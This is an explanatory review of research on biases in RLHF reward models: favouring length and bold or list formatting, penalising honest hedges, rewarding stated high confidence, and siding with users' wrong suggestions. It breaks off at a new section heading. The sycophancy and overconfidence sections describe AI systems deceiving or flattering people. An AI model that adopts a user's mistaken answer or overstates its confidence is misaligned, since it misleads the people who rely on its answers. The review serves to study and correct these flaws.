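Developers may also be choosing training data and methods that suit the tests, even without copying any test questions. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' models than for their own, and took this as a possible sign that developers had tuned models to the first version. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* says that RewardBench is close to saturation, with little room left for higher scores, and that its design favours models trained on GPT-4's preferences. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still used RM-Bench,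 JudgeBench, PPE and RewardBench 2.

### Rewordings that preserve the meaning

If a reward model has learned to judge content, small changes in wording should not change which answer it prefers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by modifying inputs from RewardBench, a benchmark on which many reward models had excellent scores. The changes, such as paraphrases and typos, preserved the inputs' meaning or at least kept the right answer better than the wrong one.

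Even minor changes reduced accuracy substantially, in some cases to well below 50%. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score far below that means the rewording led the model to prefer the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues suspect that part of the progress on standard benchmarks comes from overfitting. The strongest models in the table above came out later, so these results can't show how much of the later gains also comes from overfitting.

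A fixed set of rewordings can also become familiar. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) tries to avoid this by comparing reward models on the examples where they disagree most, so the test examples change with the models.

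## Length and formatting

Language models usually write longer answers after RLHF than before it. Researchers had noticed this by 2020, but mostly dismissed it as a quirk of the reinforcement learning algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from added length, and concluded that the reward models were the main cause of the longer answers.

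### How much of the early gain was length

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models and policy models built on Llama 7B, using three preference datasets. WebGPT contains open-ended questions with human labels. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, and readers' upvotes determine the preferred answer. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, following instructions that made one more helpful than the other.

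One study sorted the answers from before and after reinforcement learning into bands 20 tokens wide. If the average reward rises within a band, the policy model has learned to write higher-scoring answers of similar length. The rest of the gain in reward comes from writing longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training, tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
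| Share of the reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Pairs in which the chosen answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairwise accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |

On WebGPT, training more than doubled the length of the answers, but they scored almost no better than earlier answers of the same length. The 2% share is imprecise because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. A run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the average at 120 tokens and had a share of 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

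The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen target length. Language models imitating human annotators compared the resulting policy's answers with the original model's. The policy trained on length won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

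Other results in the study suggest that the judges did not simply pick the longer answer. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length wrote only 118 tokens on average. Taking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave 141 tokens but won just 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged simple padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive text to reach the target length. Without the penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and won less often (53%).

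The labels favoured longer answers only mildly, yet the reward models' scores followed length closely. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged between 0.55 and 0.72. The reward models learned little from most training pairs and gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When the scores clearly differed, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most cases where the models were confidently wrong. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that length no longer predicted the label, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing. Balancing required discarding some pairs, which may explain part of the fall.

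### What longer answers add

The comparison by bands does not separate length from what tends to come with it, such as another reason, an example or a warning about an exception. A reader can reasonably prefer an answer that includes these.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They propose that the quality $Q$ a judge sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

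$$Q(z\mid x) \propto D(z\mid x) + H(z\mid x).$$

$D$ is *desirability*, the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, but by definition not on length. $H$ is *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is given the instruction. In their account, length matters because longer answers usually contain more information.

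They tested this with GPT-4 as both writer and judge, on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. Repeating an answer three times makes it longer without adding information, and the repeated version lost to the original more often than it won. So did answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details. GPT-4 was therefore not just choosing the longer text. But when the instruction was to be detailed or concise, the detailed answers did much better, and human readers agreed. These are win rates against ordinary GPT-4 answers and against GPT-4 answers in the same 200-word range:

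| Instruction to the writer | Ordinary opponent, GPT-4 judging | Ordinary opponent, people judging | Same length range, GPT-4 judging | Same length range, people judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |

Against answers of similar length, the detailed answers' lead shrank by about two thirds when GPT-4 judged and by about half when people judged. Concise answers still lost, although their opponents could still be much longer within the 200-word range.

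By the same method, length explains less of the gain from training than in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT result. DPO made the answers of three Tulu 2 models 39% to 45% longer and raised their win rates. Against opponents of matching length, the gains were 16% to 32% smaller. However, these gains are in win rates, while Singhal and colleagues measured reward scores, and the two studies used different models and data.

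Ten scoring models also gave detailed answers the highest average score, ordinary answers the next highest and concise answers the lowest. This doesn't show whether they were rewarding useful information. An invented detail can be just as unpredictable as a true one, so a policy model can raise information mass by making things up. Desirability is supposed to offset this by lowering the score of incorrect answers, but none of these experiments paired a long right answer with a short wrong one to test whether desirability or information mass had more effect on the score.

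### Long right answers against short wrong ones

Fein and colleagues ran that comparison on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Malik and colleagues built the fourth from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while developing RewardBench 2. The oldest is a 2023 model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa, a small model designed to read text rather than write it. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 is 26%, about the same as guessing.

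The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. Fein and colleagues prepared three answers to each:

1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempted the problem 100 times, and the researchers sampled one right solution and one wrong one. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184.
2. The same language model rewrote the right solution to be "much more verbose", with more explanation, thorough detail at each step and additional context, while keeping the same answer. These versions averaged 477 words.
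3. Each reward model compared the wrong solution with the concise right one, and then with the verbose right one.

A judge of correctness should do equally well in both comparisons. The table shows how often each model preferred the right solution.

| Reward model | Right solution concise | Right solution verbose | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
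| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish right from wrong solutions of similar length, so its 83.7% accuracy reflects a bias toward long answers. It would presumably choose a padded wrong solution about as often. The four newer models were fairly accurate on these problems, but less so when the right solution was long. Malik and colleagues' model scored the short wrong solution higher in 44% of cases, up from 19%.

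Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by developers, who curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers and created the opposite preference. Correcting one bias can also cause other problems. Lamparth (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty during GRPO shortened a policy model's answers as intended but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

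Overcorrection is plausible, but the rewriting may partly explain the result. An 8-billion-parameter model added about 300 words to each solution, and it could have introduced a false statement or muddled a step while still reaching the right number. The experiment also didn't include verbose wrong solutions, which would have shown whether the newer models penalise length in general or only something in these rewrites.

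The rewrites added explanation and kept the answer. By Hu and colleagues' account, this should have increased information mass without changing correctness, so the right solution should have won more often. Only the DeBERTa model behaved that way, and the newer models did the opposite.

Hu and colleagues define desirability as independent of length, so the rewrites cannot count as less desirable just because 477 words is too many for a grade-school sum. Fein and colleagues describe this theory in terms of information *density* instead of information mass, and density fits their result better, because explaining easy steps adds words faster than it adds information. A preference for density would also explain why repeated answers lost to the originals, but not why detailed answers beat ordinary ones on AlpacaEval.

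A simpler explanation is that the value of extra text depends on the question. An answer to a request for advice can include many useful things, whereas an answer to an arithmetic problem needs nothing more once the working is clear. Hu and colleagues show convincingly that readers prefer longer answers partly for what they contain, but neither term in their two-term sum accounts for information that the reader doesn't need.

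The newer models don't always score longer answers lower. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, all five models' scores rose with length, with correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama to 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. These figures mix answers to different prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value on AlpacaEval prompts and 0.08 on GSM8K. Length therefore has little influence on most of these scores when solutions are written as a policy model would normally write them. The large effects in the table come from solutions stretched to nearly three times their usual length.

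Generative judges also differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter answers. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five of them on expanded answers and found that Llama and two Gemini models preferred the longer version, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the concise one, and GPT-4o was about neutral. All five reliably chose a complete answer over one that had been cut short, doing so 88% to 100% of the time.

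### Bold type, lists and paragraphs

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because a tester can often remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers with a particular feature, such as bold type, and made a copy of each without it. They built 200 pairs per feature and counted how often each judge preferred the version with the feature. An unbiased judge would choose that version about 50% of the time.

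| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, generative judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B, generative judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, comparison model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| FsfairX 8B, scoring model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM 8B, scoring model | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO model | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

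Most of the judges strongly preferred bold type, but they disagreed about emojis and links. Links are a doubtful test of formatting because a link to a source gives the reader access to material that the other version doesn't.

The comparison model processes both answers together, but it still favoured every feature in the table. Its preference for lists was much stronger than that of FsfairX, a scoring model that Dong and colleagues built on the same base. This makes sense because, when two texts differ only in formatting, a direct comparison has no other basis for choosing between them.

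A feature can have a high win rate but little effect on the score. A scoring model that added 0.01 for bold type would score the bold version of an answer higher every time, but the bonus would almost never outweigh a factual error. It could still matter in training, because GRPO magnifies small differences in score.

Very little data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing lists from a preference dataset, and the resulting reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected one was the same text without it. When these made up 0.14% of the data, about 100 pairs at most, the preference rose to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it was 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% of such pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. The filtering had removed all other examples of the feature, so nothing in the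 data contradicted the added pairs. The same number of pairs would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset, where lists appear in both chosen and rejected answers.

Benchmark results can hide a preference for formatting. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) divided RewardBench pairs by whether the better answer had more or less of a feature than the worse one. FsfairX was right 93% of the time when the better answer had more paragraphs and 76% when it had fewer. It was right 95% of the time when the better answer was longer and 78% when it was shorter. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter scoring model, looked almost unbiased, with 97% and 96% for length. But the two groups contain different questions, which may not be equally hard. On RM-Bench, which presents the same answers in several styles, INF-ORM's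 accuracy was 93% when the right answer had the more elaborate style and 52% when the wrong answer did.

Shinoda and colleagues also give an example of the error this produces. They compare two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The other is longer, with several paragraphs and bold type, and attributes the change to an "autumn hormone" that doesn't exist. FsfairX scored the correct answer −3.05 and the false one −3.03. The margin is only 0.02, and the answers differ in too many ways to say which feature decided it. Still, a reward model that could detect the invented hormone should have scored the false answer clearly lower.

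Newer generative judges still prefer formatted answers. Soumik tested five judges and found style effects of 0.10 to 0.76, compared with at most 0.04 for answer order. The judges mostly favoured Markdown over plain prose.

### Answers recast as comprehensive lists

Most of these studies start from a feature that researchers already suspect. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), Hamin Koo, Chanjoo Jung and colleagues at Yonsei University and Microsoft looked for unknown ones. They searched for patterns in cases where a language model's verdict differed from people's. Then they took cases where the model and people agreed, edited the answers to add a pattern, and counted how often the model's verdict changed.

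The EconoTimes article *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports how often rewriting answers reversed model judges' verdicts. The research drew on 1,830 unanimous mismatches between human and model judgements, from five public datasets. Recasting answers as comprehensive lists had the largest effect, reversing 28.6% of verdicts on average across the judges and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6% on average, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. In a separate test, changing the length of answers reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

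The 39.4% measures more than the effect of list formatting. Koo and colleagues' abstract describes the changes as "controlled input modifications", but neither it nor EconoTimes' report states that the content stayed fixed. A *comprehensive* list may well cover points that the original answer left out, and making an answer more focused on implementation changes its content. If a rewrite improved the losing answer, people might have changed their minds too. Zhang and colleagues' pairs kept the same words, so they are better evidence that formatting alone can decide a verdict, although they date from 2024 and don't show how large an error formatting can outweigh.

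## Confident wording, hedging and agreement with the user

A *hedge* is a phrase, such as "I'm not entirely sure", that signals the answer may be wrong. Unlike bold type, a hedge can help readers judge whether an answer is right, so a reward model that ignored hedges would lose useful information.

### What a hedge should cost

Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model capable of judging a task should rank answers in this order:

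$$r(\text{plain right}) \ge r(\text{hedged right}) \ge r(\text{hedged wrong}) \ge r(\text{plain wrong}).$$

A correct answer stated without hedging should rank highest because the reader can act on it without checking. Hedging makes a wrong answer less harmful because it gives the reader a reason to look further. Any correct answer should still rank above any wrong one, however either is worded.

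This order also gives a policy model a reason to hedge honestly. Suppose a hedge lowers the score of a right answer by $a$ and raises the score of a wrong one by $b$. A policy model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right gains $(1-p)b - pa$ on average by hedging, which is positive when

$$p < \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, hedging raises the expected reward when the answer is more likely wrong than right. If $b$ is three times $a$, hedging raises it whenever the answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. But if the reward model also gives lower scores to wrong answers when they are hedged, $b$ is negative and hedging never raises the expected reward, however doubtful the answer.

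Parts of the ranking are debatable because it depends on whether the answer turned out to be right, while an honest hedge depends on the evidence available at the time. A doctor who gets a two-line description of symptoms should hedge the diagnosis even if it later proves correct, and a colleague who stated the same diagnosis flatly was lucky. For questions like this, a hedged right answer arguably belongs above a plain right answer. The order of the two wrong answers is also debatable, because if a writer hedges everything, the hedges give readers no information and they learn to skip them. Putting a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one is much harder to defend.

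### "I'm not entirely sure"

Fein and colleagues tested the ranking on the five reward models from their length experiment. They took questions with known answers from four sets: grade-school maths (GSM8K), academic subjects (MMLU), factual questions with especially plausible wrong options (PlausibleQA), and mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-bench). Each answer came in two versions, "The answer is …" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …".

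The table shows averages over the four sets. The first column of figures is calculated by adding the published fall in accuracy to the second column.

| Reward model | Plain right beats plain wrong | Hedged right beats plain wrong | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 40.1% | 33.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 5.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 12.5% |
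| Malik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 26.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 5.4% |

All five models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer cut accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, from about 66% to 44%, which is worse than guessing. In maths, the hedged right answer beat the plain wrong one only 25% to 47% of the time, depending on the model.

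The size of the fall shows that many of the models' correct judgements depended on small differences in score. Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama scored the right answer higher in 72.8% of pairs, but in more than a third of those pairs, adding a single cautious phrase removed the lead.

A sound reward model would penalise a hedge less when it was uncertain about the answer, but most of these models hardly did so. On MMLU, the same Skywork model preferred the plain version of the right answer to the hedged one 99.7% of the time on questions it had ranked correctly and 98.6% of the time on questions it had ranked wrongly. The exception was Malik and colleagues' model, and only on PlausibleQA. There it preferred the plain version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the right answer correctly, but only 23.5% of the time when it had not. It also preferred hedged wrong answers to plain wrong ones 62.6%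 of the time on that set.

Training data could produce a penalty for hedging in more than one way. Hosking and colleagues found that human annotators miss more errors in assertive answers. Writers also tend to hedge when they know less, so hedged answers may be wrong more often. A reward model that can't check an answer could then learn to penalize hedging in the same way that it learns to reward length. This penalty leads to errors only when hedging is not a sign that an answer is wrong, as in this experiment.

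The test answers were single sentences with no reasoning shown, and the hedge was a stock phrase that gave no reason for doubt. An answer that identifies the one unconfirmed step is more useful to a reader, and reward models may score it differently.

### Confidence scores attached to answers

Some applications ask a language model to state its confidence as a number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how such numbers affect reward models. They took the answers in RewardBench, added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, and attached a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

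When two copies of the same answer differed only in this confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether RewardBench labels the answer chosen or rejected. When the chosen answer had a low score and the rejected one a high score, the models preferred the rejected answer much more often than without the scores. The bias was weaker when the score appeared at the end of the answer without the instruction.

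The ideal ranking prefers high confidence for a good answer, so only the results for rejected answers count against the models. Some of those results are doubtful evidence too, because a rejected answer can still be acceptable. One rejected answer in the study explains how to clean and polish a car and contains no errors. It is only the worse of two acceptable replies, so a low confidence score would not suit it either.

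Leng and colleagues then corrected the reward model by training it further on four versions of each preference pair, with high ($h$) and low ($l$) confidence attached to the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$. The loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big).$$

The method raises the score for confidence in chosen answers and lowers it for confidence in rejected ones. It needs no correctness labels, which saves the cost of collecting them, but it depends on the preference labels being right. If annotators chose a polished wrong answer, the model learns to reward confidence in that answer. Where the datasets had ratings, the researchers reduced this risk by keeping only pairs in which the two answers' ratings were far apart.

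They also trained policy models with the original and corrected reward models. The table shows calibration error for Llama 3 8B when it answered without written reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

| Reinforcement learning | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA | Professional exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 20.8 | 43.1 |
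| Original reward model, ordinary prompts | 42.5 | 17.3 | 40.8 |
| Original reward model, some prompts ask for confidence | 54.8 | 22.2 | 49.5 |
| Corrected reward model, some prompts ask for confidence | 39.9 | 12.1 | 38.5 |

The last two rows differ only in the reward model, so they are good evidence that the reward model's preference for high confidence scores made the policy model overconfident. In the third row, the policy model's scores also became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Across six test sets, a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one 50–52% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 52–61% before reinforcement learning.

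Leng and colleagues also say that ordinary reinforcement learning worsens calibration, but the second row doesn't support this, because calibration error fell on all three sets. Accuracy had risen, and that alone narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model.

Fein and colleagues later ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers, because some reward models gave higher scores to particular numbers. They recorded which label each model scored highest on the right answer to a question, and whether the model had ranked that answer top. A well-calibrated model should tend to score higher labels best on the right answers it ranks top. The correlations between label and ranking were 0.00 for the DeBERTa model, 0.07 for the small Skywork model, 0.18 for Skywork on Qwen3 8B, 0.27 for Malik and colleagues' model and 0.35 for Skywork on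 Llama.

A correlation near zero shows that the label a model prefers is almost unrelated to whether it can identify the right answer. It doesn't by itself show that the model favors high confidence, since a model that chose labels at random would also score zero. A model can also do well on this test and still misjudge hedged answers. Skywork on Llama had the best correlation, yet its accuracy fell by 27 points when the right answer was hedged, the second-largest fall of the five models.

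### When the user has already suggested an answer

Agreement with the user differs from the other features because it depends on the prompt as well as the answer. The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" agrees with some users and contradicts others, but is correct either way. Researchers use the word *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, including by agreeing with users who are wrong.

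In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in human preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a weight for each feature to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a preferred answer, though people also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

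The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, was also tested on 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model preferred a reply that agreed with the user to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the effect of agreement, because the agreeing replies were also persuasive and detailed. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time.

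This was a severe test because the researchers had produced each agreeing reply by sampling 4,096 candidates and keeping the one that another reward model ranked highest. Crowdworkers who compared the same kinds of reply also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no access to fact-checking tools, and persuasive falsehoods probably convinced them. Flattery can't explain their errors, because they weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs.

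Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model sometimes reduced sycophancy. With up to 32 ordinary answers per prompt, best-of-N selection made the chosen answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the same reward model did better when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, so without that request it was passing over answers that were more truthful.

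In a 2026 experiment, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right option highest, then added to the prompt a sentence in which the user suggested an answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer: model sides with user | User suggests the right answer: model prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
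| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Even when reward models had identified the right answer, they preferred a response that agreed with a mistaken user in 24% to 63% of cases. The 63% comes from the DeBERTa model, which performed at chance in the hedging experiment, so many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The range for the four newer models is 24% to 58%.

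The right-hand column should be 100%, since the model and the user both favour the right answer. But the small Skywork model stopped favouring the right answer in 16% of these cases, and deference to the user can't explain that. Adding any sentence to the prompt may change its scores, which could also explain some of its 43% error rate when the user is mistaken. A control with a neutral extra sentence would have shown how much.

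Four of the five models agreed with wrong suggestions most often on grade-school maths, where answers can be checked by calculation and a user's opinion should matter least. Malik and colleagues' model agreed with the mistaken user on 76% of maths questions, compared with 27% on PlausibleQA. For Skywork on Llama, the figures were 51% and 12%.

### Why agreement resists a simple correction

Users who suggest an answer are often right, and a judge that is unsure should take their suggestion into account. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a reward model picks the right one 70% of the time, and users are right 80% of the time, independently. If the model favours A and the user suggests B, the odds that A is right are

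$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 0.58,$$

or a 37% chance, so the model should side with the user. If the model were right 95% of the time on such questions, the chance would be 83% and it should stick with A. The right amount of deference depends on how reliable each of them is on that question, so no fixed deduction for agreement can be right in both cases.

This also makes the results in the table harder to interpret. A model may have given the right option the highest score by only a tiny margin, so a top score doesn't necessarily mean high confidence. Some of the cases that Fein and colleagues count as failures could come from a policy of deferring to the user that helps more often than it hurts. In their data, when Malik and colleagues' model had ranked the answers to a maths question wrongly, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 96% of the time.

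Fein and colleagues tried to remove the part of the hidden state that tracks agreement with the user, using a projection method that had worked well for hedging. On BIG-bench, Skywork on Qwen3 8B then favoured mistaken users' answers in 16.0% of cases, down from 36.5%. But correct suggestions also fixed fewer of its mistakes, 16.8% instead of 57.0%. For Malik and colleagues' model in maths, both measures got worse. It favoured mistaken users' answers in 89% of cases instead of 76%, and correct suggestions fixed 28% of its mistakes instead of 96%.

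Agreement with a right suggestion and agreement with a wrong one look much alike in the model's hidden states, which suggests why an edit that weakens one tends to weaken the other. A simple linear classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.81 to 1.00 at telling hedged answers from plain ones.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models rather than reward models, using 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, although by the calculation above firmness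 should matter a great deal. Post-training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference training, so these results don't establish that reward models are the cause.

Sycophancy may also be several distinct behaviours that look alike. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three proposed kinds in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text could barely tell them apart (57.8% accuracy), but they were perfectly separable in the model's internal states from the fourteenth layer onward. If the same is true of reward models, correcting one kind could leave the others unchanged.

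Some evidence suggests that broader edits can help. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) adjust a reward model's final layer for several features, chosen to suit each dataset. They report less sycophancy both in answers selected with the edited model and in policy models trained on it, while Claude Sonnet 5 judged overall quality to be similar. Testing whether this avoids the trade-off would also require measuring how often the edited model still favors answers that agree with users who are right.

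## Why wrong mathematics is preferred to right mathematics

Length and formatting explain only some of the errors reward models make in mathematics. On RM-Bench, the leading reward model of 2024 still chose the wrong solution in about a third of the maths pairs whose two solutions had the same style. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a reward model whose scores for right and wrong answers to GSM8K's grade-school problems overlapped substantially, so that some right answers scored below wrong answers to the same problem. To get a clean test set, the researchers kept only pairs in which the right answer scored at least 2 points higher, which excluded the misjudged pairs that need explaining.

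A reward model might prefer a wrong solution for three main reasons. It may score the solution without checking it against the problem. It may be unable to solve the problem, and so have no correct answer to check against. Or it may detect the error but still score the solution higher for its other qualities.

### One false step against one terse line

Suppose a tank holds 120 litres of water. Ann drains a third of it, and then a quarter of what is left. How much remains? One solution consists of a single line, "120 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 60 litres", and is right. The other is more fluent:

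1. A third of 120 is 40, so Ann first drains 40 litres.
2. That leaves 120 − 40 = 80 litres.
3. A quarter of 120 is 30, so Ann then drains 30 litres.
4. Therefore 80 − 30 = 50 litres remain.

Only step 3 is wrong, because Ann drains a quarter of the remaining 80 litres, not of the original 120. Any current language model can do this calculation, so it stands in for a harder problem. All three suspected causes could lead the reward model to prefer the fluent solution, but they differ in why it would do so and in what would reverse its preference.

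| Suspected cause | Why the wrong solution wins | Change that should reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No check against the problem | The steps fit together, and only the problem shows that the quarter is of the wrong amount | Replace the misreading with a slip in arithmetic, such as 80 − 20 = 50 |
| Inability to solve the problem | With no answer of its own, the model goes by which solution looks more expert | Use an easier problem, or supply the right answer |
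| Credit for plausible work | Three of the four steps earn credit, while the single line shows little working | Ask only which final answer is right |

The last row depends on how the judge gives marks. Suppose it gives one mark for each of four amounts (the water first drained, the water left, the water drained next and the final amount) and doesn't penalize later steps for an early error. The fluent solution gets three marks, because step 4 subtracts correctly given the earlier error. The terse solution gets one, because it states only the final amount.

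### Checking the solution against the problem

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models use the question at all. They removed the question, swapped it for one from another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. In other runs they kept the question and deleted the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They measured how much the scores changed and how well the reward models could still pick a good solution.

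All their reward models were trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, so none was a preference model. One was an *outcome model*, which judges a finished solution as a whole. The others were *process reward models*, which score each step, though only the last step's score counted. The table shows average percentage accuracy on four maths benchmarks. The Skywork reward models chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, and the Llama reward models chose among 8 from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

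| Reward model | No selection | Question shown | Question removed | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, process, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, process, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, outcome, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, process, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Nobody can tell whether "50 litres" is right without knowing what Ann did, yet the smaller Skywork model scored 66.5 with the question and 66.1 without it. Selection had added only about 2 points even with the question, so there was little gain to lose. For the Llama outcome model, selection added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it. Deleting the second half of every solution lowered that model's score about as much as deleting the question did, to 32.6. For that model, at least, it is hard to argue that the question matters much less than the reasoning.

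Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent and not whether it follows from the problem. Their own results with altered questions count against the stronger version of this. Changing the numbers in the question shifted the scores of the smaller Skywork model more than removing the question did, with the largest shifts on GSM8K. A model that ignored the question could not have reacted. And the reaction is at least partly proper, since a right solution for a 120-litre tank is wrong for a 150-litre one. (The measure was the absolute change in score, so it doesn't show how often the scores fell.)

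A better and more mundane explanation is that written solutions usually repeat the numbers and the task, so a reward model that sees only the solution can work out most of the question. When the model also sees the question, it can detect a solution that contradicts it. Without the question, it would miss the error in the tank example if it relied on the fluent solution's incorrect restatement of the problem. A slip in arithmetic would be visible with or without the question.

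The experiments don't directly test whether the reward model detects misreadings and slips at different rates. A direct test would use pairs of wrong solutions, one with a misreading and one with a slip, and count how often the model detects each. The experiments also didn't measure preference models, which may well rely on coherence even more. Preference training gives a model less reason to use the problem statement than correctness training does, because annotators' labels partly reflect taste.

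### Judging what one cannot solve

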